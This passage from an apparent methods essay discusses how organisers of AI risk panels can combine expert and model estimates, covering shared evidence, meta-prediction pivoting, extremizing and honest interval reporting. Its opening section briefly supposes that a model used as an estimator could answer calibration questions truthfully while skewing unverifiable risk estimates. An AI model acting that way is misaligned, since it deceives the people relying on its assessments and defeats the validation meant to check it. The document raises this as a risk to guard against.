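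Using another company's model as the estimator would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but it would not remove blind spots that the companies' models share, and the correlations above suggest they share many. Models also aren't independent of the human experts, because they learned from what those experts and their colleagues wrote. Spiro compared forecasting biases across subject areas and found that people's biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with those of later models. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covered just five subject areas.

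Jackson and colleagues ask for rigorous validation, several different methods, and panels that combine automated estimates with human oversight, but they do not conclude that organisers should exclude models. Validation works reasonably well against honest error, at least on questions that resemble the real one. It works less well against strategic error, because a model that recognises a calibration question could answer it truthfully and still skew the estimates nobody can check. A model's low estimate of danger should therefore not justify removing a safeguard. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust a model's estimate even when it is as accurate as an expert's.

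An organiser who includes a model should count it as one source, however many personas it plays. Suppose five human experts and ten personas of one model are all equally accurate. Errors correlate at 0.75 between any two personas and at 0.3 between all other pairs. The five humans alone are equivalent to 2.3 independent experts. Averaging all fifteen answers equally lowers this to 1.9, because the model gets two thirds of the weight. Averaging the personas first and entering the result as a sixth member raises it to 2.4.

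That gain is small, and models may be more useful for checking the panel than for joining it. As with the ransom question, a cheap trial run can expose ambiguous wording before any human expert sees it. An organiser can also remove one document from the briefing, ask the model again and see how far the estimate moves. When *Scalable Delphi* added recent observations to a study of melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. If adding or removing a document moves the estimate a lot, errors in that document could mislead the human panel too, although people may weigh it differently.

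### When panel members ask the same chatbot

A panel with no simulated members can still depend on a model if its members consult one. Suppose twelve experts make independent errors, and each moves 30% of the way towards the same chatbot's answer, which is about as accurate as their own. Each expert becomes more accurate, but the chatbot's error enters every answer. The panel's average is only as precise as that of 7.6 experts working unaided. If they move halfway, the figure is 3.7. Using different chatbots would help only as far as the chatbots' errors differ.

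We don't know whether this happens on AI risk panels. Spiro made the most direct attempt to measure it elsewhere, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers language models give, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

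This is weak reassurance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may be harder to sway than most people. The second forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. The model answers came from 2025 systems and may differ from those ChatGPT gave at the time. Spiro calls for an experiment that randomly assigns forecasters to work with or without AI help.

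For now, an organiser can add a column to the source audit recording which models each member used, what they asked, and whether they asked before or after giving a first estimate. Asking members to make that first estimate without a chatbot takes little effort. If the organiser wants the panel to have a model's view, they can show it to everyone afterwards, labelled as a single source.

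## Combining answers that rest on the same evidence

Most organisers average the experts' answers. A test report that twelve experts have read influences the average through all twelve answers, while an experiment that only one expert has seen influences it through one. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine opinions that share evidence. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, build on that work with the principle that a decision maker should combine the evidence behind the opinions and count each shared item once.

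### Beliefs as counts

Babic and colleagues treat a belief about a rate as a count of successes and failures. Someone who has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and someone who has seen 3 heads in 10 both put the chance of heads at 30%, but new tosses should change the second person's estimate much more. If they saw no tosses in common, together they have seen 33 heads in 110. Any tosses they both saw appear in both totals and have to be subtracted once.

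Suppose expert 1 knows of r₁ successes in n₁ trials and expert 2 knows of r₂ successes in n₂ trials, and both know of the same r₀ successes in n₀ of those trials. The pooled estimate is then

(r₁ + r₂ − r₀) / (n₁ + n₂ − n₀).

In the full model, the experts start from a common prior belief, which works like a few imaginary trials and also counts only once. The examples below leave out the prior unless stated otherwise.

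Two hypothetical experts estimate how often an AI agent completes a hacking task. Both have seen the developer's 30 test runs, of which 3 succeeded. Each has also made 10 private runs, of which 6 succeeded. Each expert therefore knows of 9 successes in 40 runs and answers 22.5%, so the average of their answers is also 22.5%. But together they know of 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 successes in 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 runs, a success rate of 30%.

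The average is too low because it counts the developer's runs twice. It is equivalent to 18 successes in 80 runs, but 60 of those 80 are the developer's 30 runs counted once for each expert, so the developer's result gets 75% of the weight instead of 60%. Double counting also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. In this model, a belief based on n trials has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/(n + 1)], where p is the estimated rate. That gives 4.6 percentage points for the 80 apparent runs and 6.4 for the 50 real ones.

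The calculation treats all 50 runs as repetitions of one test. That assumption is doubtful here, because chance alone would rarely produce a success rate of 10% in the developer's runs and 60% in the private ones. Perhaps the experts gave the agent better tools or more time. An organiser would need to see the runs listed to notice the difference and ask about it, because the two answers are both 22.5%.

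Counting works the same way when experts disagree. In an example from Babic and colleagues, two members of a hiring committee at Netflix each know eight shows by the same developer. Ahmed knows six successes and two failures, and Beatrice knows two successes and six failures, including the two that Ahmed knows. With a prior worth one success and one failure, Ahmed puts the developer's chance of success at 70% and Beatrice puts it at 30%. Averaging their estimates gives 50%, but pooling the shows and counting the shared failures once gives 9/16, or 56%.

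Evidence about AI risk rarely comes as a list of comparable trials. An expert may instead have read incident reports or watched novices struggle in a laboratory. An organiser can still estimate how many trials an expert's opinion is worth by taking the formula for the standard deviation and solving it for n. An answer of 22.5% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points is worth about 40 trials. This method would give overconfident experts too much weight, and each expert would still have to say how much of their belief comes from material that others have seen. The source audit can help them estimate that share, although "about half" may be the best answer available.

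### Answers outside the range of opinions

Both experts in the example said 22.5%, so no set of weights that adds up to one can turn their answers into 30%. Even the best weights from a known correlation matrix can't do this, and neither can the 2024 heuristic by Soule and colleagues. All these methods start from the experts' answers, and the evidence behind an answer can't be recovered from the answer itself. If the developer's 30 runs had included 9 successes and the private runs none, each expert would still have known of 9 successes in 40 runs and said 22.5%, but the pooled evidence would have been 9 successes in 50 runs, or 18%.

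When experts agree, the pooled estimate shifts from their common answer toward their private evidence, and the shift grows with the size of the panel. If twelve experts had each made 10 private runs with 6 successes, all twelve would still say 22.5%, but their combined evidence would be 75 successes in 150 runs, or 50%.

Babic and colleagues also calculate how far off the average could be when nobody knows the overlap. If two equally well-informed experts both answer p, the pooled estimate lies between p/(2 − p) and 2p/(1 + p). It is lowest if the experts share all their successes and none of their failures, and highest if they share all their failures and none of their successes. If both answer 22.5%, the limits are 12.7% and 36.7%. For twelve experts who all answer 22.5%, the same reasoning gives limits of 2.4% and 78%. That range is too wide for most decisions, so the organiser needs to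 learn more about what the experts share.

### Asking what the others will say

An organiser can get some of this information by asking each expert for a meta-prediction, which is an estimate of the other members' average answer. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, proposed using meta-predictions to separate shared from private information. Palley and Soll (2019) called the method "pivoting" in the journal version, *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*.

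In the example with 50 runs, each expert knows that the other has seen the developer's 3 successes in 30 runs and has made 10 private runs. The expert doesn't know how those private runs went, so expects them to succeed at the expert's own estimate of the rate, 22.5%, which gives 2.25 successes. The expert therefore predicts that the other will answer (3 + 2.25)/40, or 13.1%. In the reversed case, where the developer's runs had 9 successes and the private runs none, the prediction is (9 + 2.25)/40, or 28.1%. The meta-predictions differ by 15 percentage points even though the experts' own answers are the same in both cases.

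To see how the correction works, let s be the success rate in the shared evidence, t the average rate in the private evidence, and w the weight that each expert gives to their own private evidence. Here s is 10%, t is 60% and w is 10/40, or 0.25. If f is the average answer and g is the average meta-prediction, then

f = (1 − w)s + wt,

g = (1 − w)s + wf.

The equations differ only in the last term, because experts use their own estimates in place of private results they have not seen. Subtracting the equations gives f − g = w(t − f), and therefore

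t = f + (f − g)/w.

In a large crowd, there is so much private evidence that the shared evidence hardly matters, and t is the best estimate. The organiser can observe f and g but usually doesn't know w. Since w cannot exceed 1, however, the distance from f to t is at least as large as the gap f − g. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" therefore moves the average by exactly that gap:

minimal pivot = f + (f − g).

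In the example, this gives 22.5% + 9.4%, or 31.9%, and in the reversed case it gives 16.9%. Both results are much closer than the average to the figures from the pooled evidence (30% and 18%), and the organiser can calculate them without seeing any test runs.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for moving twice as far, to f + 2(f − g). Rilling's model also allows for experts who have only the shared evidence. If a proportion q of a large crowd has private evidence, moving the average by k times the gap multiplies its error by 1 − kqw. Since qw lies between 0 and 1, this factor stays between −1 and 1 if k is at most 2. Twice the gap is therefore the largest step that cannot give a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average, whatever q and w are. Rilling calculates that if all values of q and w are equally likely, the double step beats the minimal pivot about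 94% of the time.

That guarantee does not extend to small panels, as the example shows when every expert has the same 10 private runs' worth of evidence, with 6 successes.

| Experts | Average | Minimal pivot | Double step | Pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5% | 31.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 31.9% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| 12 | 22.5% | 31.9% | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| Unlimited | 22.5% | 31.9% | 41.3% | 60.0% |

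With two experts, the double step is further from the pooled evidence than the average was. With five it happens to match the pooled evidence exactly, and with twelve it is still too small. The formulas don't include the number of experts, so the organiser has to adjust for it.

Both methods depend on strong assumptions. All the experts must have seen the same shared evidence, and each expert's private evidence must be unrelated to the others' and equally informative. The experts must also know roughly how much private evidence the others have, combine their own with the shared evidence sensibly, and report what they really think. On a risk panel, the first assumption is usually the weakest, because subgroups often share documents that the rest of the panel hasn't seen.

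### Peker's algorithm

*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) uses the same two questions but makes a different correction. The organiser calculates the share of meta-predictions that exceed the average answer, then picks the expert answer that has about the same share of answers above it. If 10% of the meta-predictions are above the average answer, the estimate is the answer at the 90th percentile.

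The reasoning follows from the equations for pivoting. An expert who answers x will make the meta-prediction (1 − w)s + wx. In a large crowd, the average answer is (1 − w)s + wθ, where θ is the truth. The meta-prediction is larger than the average answer only if x is larger than θ. So the share of meta-predictions above the average answer equals the share of answers above the truth, and the organiser can use this share to work out where in the ranking of answers the truth must lie.

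Suppose ten experts have all seen a set of tests with a success rate of 10%, and each has also run a private set of the same size. Their answers are 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 32 and 38%, which average 22.5%. Each expert gives half the weight to the shared tests, so an expert who answers x% predicts that the others will average (5 + x/2)%. Only the expert who answered 38% predicts an average above 22.5%, namely 24%. Because one prediction in ten is too high, Peker's algorithm picks the answer that has one of the ten answers above it, 32%. Pooling all eleven sets of tests gives 32.7%. The minimal pivot gives 28.8% and the double step gives 35%.

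The algorithm always returns an answer that some expert gave, which protects against overcorrection but means it cannot help when everyone agrees. In the example with two experts, it returns 22.5%. Peker therefore expects it to do best in larger groups whose members disagree a lot, and suggests simple methods or the minimal pivot for very small groups.

### How the methods have performed

Palley and Soll tested pivoting on biased coins, whose true chance of heads they knew. Participants saw some flips that were shown to everybody and, in most cases, some that were shown only to them. They then estimated how many of 100 new flips would be heads and predicted what others would say. Rilling compared the methods on these data and on food, trivia and basketball questions from other experiments. The table gives root-mean-square errors for six of the twelve data sets.

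| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Double step | Peker's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Coins, a subgroup shares extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Prices of groceries | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 | 403 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.428 |

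The double step beat the average on all twelve data sets and had the lowest error on eight. Rilling also calculated in hindsight the multiple of the gap that would have worked best on each data set. It was always above one, and above five on half of them. Shared information had evidently pulled the averages far from the truth. But the gains were largest on coins, where the experimenters had built the evidence to fit the model, and on trivia. They were smaller for groceries (12%) and calories (9%), and close to zero for basketball.

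For some coins, a subgroup of people had all seen the same extra flips. Many risk panels are similar, as when several members have read a developer's confidential report. None of the methods had a statistically significant advantage over the average for the coins with a subgroup.

All these crowds were also much larger than a typical panel, with at least 46 people. Peker drew smaller groups from the coin data to see how many judges the algorithm needs. With ten judges, the 95% interval for its improvement over the average ran from a clear loss to a clear gain. The interval was entirely above zero only with about 30 judges or more. The interval for its improvement over the minimal pivot included zero at every group size up to 100. The coin data therefore give an organiser with twelve experts no good reason to prefer Peker's algorithm to the minimal pivot, which is simpler.

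The minimal pivot may help less with questions about rare dangers. Palley and Soll found that participants' estimates and their guesses about others' estimates both drifted towards 50, probably because people came to the experiment believing that coins are fair. As a result, the pivot helped most with coins that were nearly fair and least with coins whose chance of heads was close to 0 or 100%. Many of the probabilities that matter in AI risk are close to zero. People may have no such expectation about epidemics or cyberattacks, but an organiser should not assume that the average improvement in the table applies at 1%.

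### How far to move away from 50%

The counting model deals with rates. Separate evidence has a stronger effect when a panel judges whether a single event will happen. Babic and colleagues contrast the two cases. If two experts each know of about 100 successes in 1,000 separate trials, the pooled rate is still around 10%. But suppose two experts start from even odds about one event, see separate evidence, and each end up at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by nine, so together they should reach odds of 1 to 81, or about 1%.

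*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows how overlap changes this calculation. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one with two heads, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the combined answer is 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, the combined answer is 4/5, which is closer to 1 than the average of their forecasts. Moving an average towards 0 or 1 is called extremizing, and forecasters had often done it by trial and error because it improved their scores.

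The general model has a pool of many small pieces of information, some pointing towards the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters share a proportion λ of their information. Each states the probability that the total is positive, given the part they have seen.

To combine N such forecasts, the organiser converts each probability to a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 30% becomes −0.52. The organiser averages these positions, multiplies the average by

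m√[(1 − δ)/(1 − mδ)], where m = N/[1 + (N − 1)λ],

and converts the result back to a probability. The quantity m is the formula for the effective number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the error correlation ρ. If everybody has the same information, m is 1 and the average stays where it is.

Suppose twelve experts each have a tenth of the relevant information and their average is 30%. If any two of them share 90% of their information, the combined probability is 28%. At 50% overlap it is 15%, and at 30% overlap it is 5%. A panel whose members have read the same few reports should therefore move its average very little. Satopää and colleagues recommend plain averaging for people who work closely together, and note that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing.

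A test of the model on 123 political events used early forecasts from 44 superforecasters, with about 24 forecasts per event. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.132 for the simple average and 0.123 for the model, an improvement of about 7%. The model needed no past outcomes because it estimated δ and λ for each event from the forecasts alone. These estimates assume that better-informed people give answers further from 50% and that people with the same information give similar answers.

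This is compatible with the earlier result that the spread of answers cannot reveal a shared error. The spread is informative here only because the model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. If the panel members have all misread the danger in the same way, that assumption is false, and nothing in the model would reveal the error.

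The model also assumes the event had a 50% chance before anyone saw evidence. For a rare danger, this assumption can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose past experience puts the yearly probability of an attack at 1%, and two experts with separate evidence each raise it to 5%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so the combined evidence should multiply them by about 27, raising the probability to 21.5%. Starting from 50% instead, the same two answers would combine to 0.3%. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that other priors are possible and chose 50% as the least informative. On a panel about catastrophic risk, the organiser should first agree a base rate with the experts. Any adjustment to the combined estimate, if one is made at all, should then move it away from that base rate.

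### Learning from questions with known answers

A more recent Bayesian model avoids some of these assumptions by learning from a record of answers. In this model, each answer depends on the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty, and forecasters' answers are correlated because they answer the same questions. Some questions are easy for nearly everyone, others leave nearly everyone guessing, and a few are trick questions that most people confidently get wrong.

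In the test of this model, 85 students gave probabilities that each of 180 statements was true. For each statement, the model learned from the other 179 and their correct answers, then combined the 85 probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.118. The best competing method scored 0.125, and the best of several similar models that treat forecasters as independent scored 0.141. The models that assumed independence produced combined probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Allowing for correlation made the combined probabilities more cautious and more accurate.

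Risk panels cannot easily copy this because the model needs a large set of similar questions with known answers, and the students' statements were ordinary general knowledge. The model also cannot represent subgroups with their own correlations, such as colleagues from one laboratory.

Trick questions cause the most trouble. If all the experts say that an AI model is safe, they may have answered an easy question correctly or all got a trick question wrong, and their answers look the same either way. The aggregation model weighs these possibilities by how common trick questions were in the record, which it estimated at 14% for the students. At that rate, a set of only ten calibration questions would have a 22% chance of containing no trick questions, and the organiser might then conclude that the panel is never confidently wrong.

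### When experts guess badly about one another

For most questions about danger, then, an organiser without an answer key has to rely on listing the evidence or on meta-predictions. Meta-predictions add only one question to the form, but they can mislead.

Pivoting can fail because it treats experts' wrong guesses about each other's answers as signs of private evidence. In the example with 50 runs, each expert expects the other to say 13.1%, which is 9.4 points too low, and the error does come from private evidence. But people also misjudge their colleagues for other reasons. Suppose each expert believes, from the tone of public debate, that the other is an alarmist who will say 30%. The gap is now −7.5 points, so the minimal pivot lowers the estimate to 15% and the double step lowers it to 7.5%, although the evidence supports 30%. The organiser can compare the guesses with the actual average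 as soon as the answers are in, but the comparison won't show whether an error came from private evidence or from a prejudice about colleagues.

Random errors in meta-predictions also matter, especially on small panels. If twelve experts' meta-predictions each contain an independent error of 15 points, their average has an error of about 4.3 points. The minimal pivot adds that 4.3-point error to the estimate, and the double step adds 8.7 points. With 100 experts, these errors would be 1.5 and 3 points. An expert who assumes that everyone else shares their view distorts the estimate less, because this narrows the gap between the average prediction and the average meta-prediction and keeps the estimate close to the average prediction.

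Even perfect predictions of other experts' answers cannot correct an error that no expert has private evidence against. If ten experts have read only the flawed evaluation report that puts novices' success at 40%, all of them will answer 40% and predict that the others will too. The gap between answers and predictions is then zero, so the estimate stays at 40%. The same happens if some experts ran private tests but scored them in the same flawed way. Counting each report only once would not help either, because the report itself is wrong.

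Incentives to answer honestly are also weaker on danger questions. Peker proves that experts do best by answering honestly, provided everyone else does and the organiser rewards both answers with a suitable scoring rule. On a risk panel, the organiser can reward accurate meta-predictions the same day, but may never learn the truth needed to reward the estimates. An expert who wants to raise the result could also give a deliberately low meta-prediction, which widens the gap.

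A meta-prediction is useful only while the experts do not know one another's evidence. After a discussion, they can predict the average well simply because they have just heard it. The organiser should therefore ask for meta-predictions along with the first private estimates.

None of these experiments used a panel of a dozen specialists or a question about AI risk, so it would be rash to replace the panel's average with a pivoted figure. The gap is more useful as a prompt for discussion. If members' own estimates are well above those they expect from the others, several members may hold private evidence of greater danger. Once discussion brings out that evidence, the organiser can add it to the source audit and combine the evidence directly, counting each shared item once.

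## Reporting what the agreement is worth

A regulator or company board usually receives a panel's estimate, an interval and the number of experts who took part. It sees the source audit and the assumed ρ only if the organiser includes them in the report. Leaving them out matters because most people in experiments don't allow for shared sources, even when they have all the information they need to do so.

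### How readers treat repeated evidence

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured people's tendency to treat dependent opinions as independent. Over ten rounds, participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group of 47 people saw all four. Another 47 saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each averaging that estimate with one other computer's. They could recover the other three estimates by doubling each report and subtracting the first estimate.

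Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives the first computer's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, because that estimate is one of the numbers and makes up half of each of the other three. In one round the true number was 10,000. The four original estimates averaged 7,232, but the numbers on the screen averaged 4,888 because the first computer's estimate was far too low.

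Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for undoing the overlap correctly, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group, so the typical person in the first group gave the shared source about half the weight. Tripling the stakes barely changed the first group's median (0.65), and scores did not improve over the ten rounds. In experimental markets, the two medians were similar, at 0.69 and 0.04. When a statistical model sorted the participants into two types, about 17% made almost no error and the rest scored 0.79 on average.

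*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used material closer to a panel report. Two groups of participants read five articles about Japan's economy, four predicting that it would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. In one group, the four favourable articles each cited a different expert, while in the other they all cited the same one. A baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the economy would keep improving. The table gives the results of this and four further experiments, each with 240 people.

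| Material | Gain over baseline, independent sources | Gain over baseline, one repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, sources recalled before rating | 14 | 11 |
| News articles, only readers who had called independent sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on whether a bear was at a school | 23 | 4 |

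The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone who writes reports, because these readers had just endorsed the correct principle, but it is also the least certain. The six-point gap was not statistically significant, but only about 40 people in each condition had given that answer, so a moderate discount could easily have gone undetected. The bear articles show that people understand repetition when four reports trace back to one eyewitness. An AI risk panel is more like the economy articles, because its members interpret evidence rather than just witness an event.

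If four journalists choose to quote the same economist, readers might have a good reason to trust that economist. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy tested this idea in 2020 in *Social influence and informational independence*. They showed 200 people five cartoon townspeople's opinions about an election and the television channels the townspeople had watched. Participants moved towards the townspeople's view by almost the same amount whether the five had watched two channels or four. It made no difference whether the townspeople had chosen their channels or received them at random. In an earlier study by Mercier and Miton, people did give less weight to friends who had all heard about a restaurant from the same person. Sulik and colleagues suspect that those participants were reacting to hearsay, since the independent friends seemed to have eaten there themselves.

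Later work qualifies the finding. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 US adults each judged 60 real claims, and most were as persuaded by a consensus from shared sources as by an independent one. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, reports that only 23% of them consistently preferred the independent kind. In that paper's own two experiments, 132 and 146 people saw up to ten social media posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited the same expert or different ones. After that, posts citing the same expert added little, while posts citing new experts continued to persuade. People evidently discount repetition eventually, but a reader of a panel report sees the experts' agreement only once.

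Explaining how sources depend on each other helps people judge what their agreement is worth. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes an experiment in which independent sources became more persuasive than repeated ones once participants learned that the independent sources had used different data and methods. Alister, Perfors and Ransom reached a similar conclusion in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*. In Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the median error was zero in a simpler version of the task. Most participants had the skills to do the calculation, and drawing their attention to the overlap changed their answers a great deal.

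A report should therefore name the shared source, explain why it matters and do the arithmetic for the reader. A footnote listing the documents members received would probably change few minds. None of these participants was an official reading a risk assessment, so the size of the effect on officials is unknown. Giving the report to a committee may not help much either. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which small groups, like individuals, often treated correlated signals as independent.

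### What an ordinary interval leaves out

Confidence intervals make the problem worse because they appear to cover every source of error. If twelve experts' individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of their mean is 4.3 points. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error is √6.5, or 2.55, times as large, which is 11.0 points.

An analyst who has only the twelve answers will usually report a standard error even smaller than 4.3 points. Shared error does not add to the spread of the answers, so their standard deviation will typically be 10.6 points instead of 15, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of 3.1. If the panel's mean is 30%, the published interval of two standard errors on each side runs from 24% to 36%, but an interval that allows for the correlation runs from 8% to 52%.

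The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave a mean estimate of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new panels at random from the members' answers, allowing repeats, and records how much the mean varies. The interval describes how much the mean might have changed if the study had recruited other people from the same pool. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the actual risk lies between 17% and 26%, because the values are beliefs and not calibrated frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues warn.

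Bootstrapping also treats each member's answer as a separate draw. By the last round, members had seen histograms of one another's ratings twice, and any convergence this caused would have narrowed the interval.

A rough correction suggests that even a small correlation between members' errors could make the estimate much less precise. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. If their errors correlated at just 0.1, the standard error would be about 5 points with 34 raters and 11 points with 163. It is larger for the bigger group because the same interval from more people implies that individuals disagreed more. The calculation assumes that answers are roughly normally distributed, which probabilities near zero are not, and it leaves out any bias common to the whole panel. Saeri and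 colleagues suggest one such bias, which is that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

The study also calls its results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". By this standard, an estimate of about 2% would be consistent with one of 21.5%, so two results can count as consistent while lying far outside each other's intervals. A fair summary is that the panel's average belief was 21.5%, and that a second panel recruited in the same way would probably have averaged between 17% and 26%.

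Readers can also overlook correlation between questions. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 18 were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under every risk, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for the joint probability. A report that lists several estimates needs the same warning beside the list, so that readers don't combine them as if they were independent.

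### What a unanimous panel can mean

On a yes-or-no question, a panel may produce only a count of votes, with no interval. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions if the advisers are independent, and far more often if they are correlated.

The correlation in this simulation is not the ρ used so far, which compares the errors themselves. Each adviser gets a hidden score on every question,

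Zᵢ = √r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × εᵢ,

where Z₀ is a random component that all the advisers share and εᵢ belongs to adviser i alone. Both are standard normal. The adviser is right if the score falls below 0.524, which happens 70% of the time. The correlation r is between two advisers' hidden scores. The correlation between their actual mistakes, marked simply as right or wrong, is lower. In the table, the frequencies of unanimous error come from the simulation, and the other columns follow from the same model.

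| Correlation of hidden scores | Correlation of mistakes | All 14 wrong | All 14 right | Unanimity multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 20 million | 0.7% of questions | about 140,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 1 in 2,000 | 6% | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 in 66 | 20% | about 13 |

The last column is the chance that all the advisers are right divided by the chance that all are wrong, assuming that they are equally accurate whichever answer is true. A single adviser multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so at a hidden correlation of 0.5 the unanimous panel provides about as much evidence as three independent advisers who agree, which is still useful. But if the question is whether a model is safe to release, an organiser who believes the first row will think a mistake is practically impossible when it could happen once in every 66 such questions.

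A divided vote does not prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose mistakes correlate at about 0.37. This panel splits two against two on 40% of questions, while an independent panel does so on 26%. The report therefore has to give the sources behind the votes as well as the count.

### A model paragraph

The paragraph below reports an invented panel's answer to a question about a capability threshold. The developer must add stronger safeguards if at least 20% of novices could complete a hazardous laboratory procedure with the model's help.

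> Twelve experts estimated the share of novices who could complete the procedure with the model's help. Their mean answer was 12%, against a threshold of 20%. Eight of them relied mainly on the developer's own test report, so a mistake in that report could affect most of the panel. Two relied on unpublished tests they had run themselves, and two on their experience of training laboratory staff. The mean answers of these three groups were 9%, 15% and 21%. The organisers had no calibration questions, so before opening the answers they used the source audit to estimate that the average correlation between two members' errors was between 0.2 and 0.5. At those values, the panel is worth between 3.8 and 1.8 independent experts, and the mean has a standard error between 3.5 and 6.2 percentage points. The developer had agreed in advance to add the safeguards unless the mean was at least two standard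 errors below 20%. The mean meets this condition only if the correlation is below 0.27. The panel therefore does not settle the question, and the developer will add the safeguards while an outside laboratory repeats the tests. None of these figures allows for a bias that all twelve experts share.

The individual answers have a standard deviation of 6 points. The usual formula would give a standard error of 1.7 points, and the mean plus two standard errors would be only 15.5%. A conventional report would have said that twelve experts placed the model comfortably below the threshold.

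Unlike the corrected interval, the group means show that both smaller groups, which had evidence of their own, gave higher answers than the eight members who had read the developer's report. Weighting the groups equally would raise the estimate from 12% to 15%. The four people in the smaller groups are too few to show that the report is wrong, but their higher answers are a reason to check it first. If readers could identify members from such small groups, the organiser can merge the two and report their joint mean of 18%.

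If the answers had been closer together, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean would have cleared the margin at both ends of the range. The paragraph could then have said that the decision is the same for any correlation from 0.2 to 0.5, which is more useful to a board than a single best guess for ρ.

### Could a decision-maker dismiss any consensus this way?

Almost every group of experts shares some training, reading and acquaintances. A company that dislikes a panel's warning could point to these links, set ρ at 0.9, and conclude that the twelve experts count as only 1.1 independent experts. Someone who likes the result could set ρ at zero and count all twelve.

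Raising ρ widens the interval without moving the panel's mean, so a discounted warning does not become evidence of safety. But it can still change a decision, because decision-makers combine the panel's estimate with their own. Suppose a board starts from an estimate of 5%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the panel's mean is 28%. If the board weights the two by their precision and gives the panel a standard error of 3.5 points, it ends at about 20.5%, just over the 20% threshold for adding safeguards. If a higher ρ raises the panel's standard error to 6.2 points, the board ends at about 14%. A board that can choose ρ after reading the experts' answers can therefore, in effect, choose whether to add safeguards.

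The remedy is for the organiser to write down the rules before anyone sees the answers: the source audit, the range for ρ with reasons, the margin the decision requires, and what will happen if the result changes within that range. An outside body can hold a dated copy. Any rival estimate has to go through the same audit. If the board's 5% came from the developer's report, it shares an error with most of the panel, so the board cannot average it in as a separate source.

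The same discount must also apply whether the panel's mean is above or below the threshold. In the model paragraph, the mean was 8 points below. If it had been 28%, which is 8 points above, with the same spread, the gap would still equal two standard errors at a correlation of 0.27. A company that calls the alarming panel inconclusive at ρ = 0.4 must therefore call the reassuring one inconclusive too. It can reasonably favour caution when deciding how to act on an inconclusive result, but that is a separate decision.

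Psychologists already commit themselves in this way. Yousif and colleagues registered their sample sizes before collecting data. In their third experiment, when they dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, readers appeared to discount the repeated source a little after all. Because they had chosen that analysis after seeing the data, they registered it, ran the experiment again, and got the same result.

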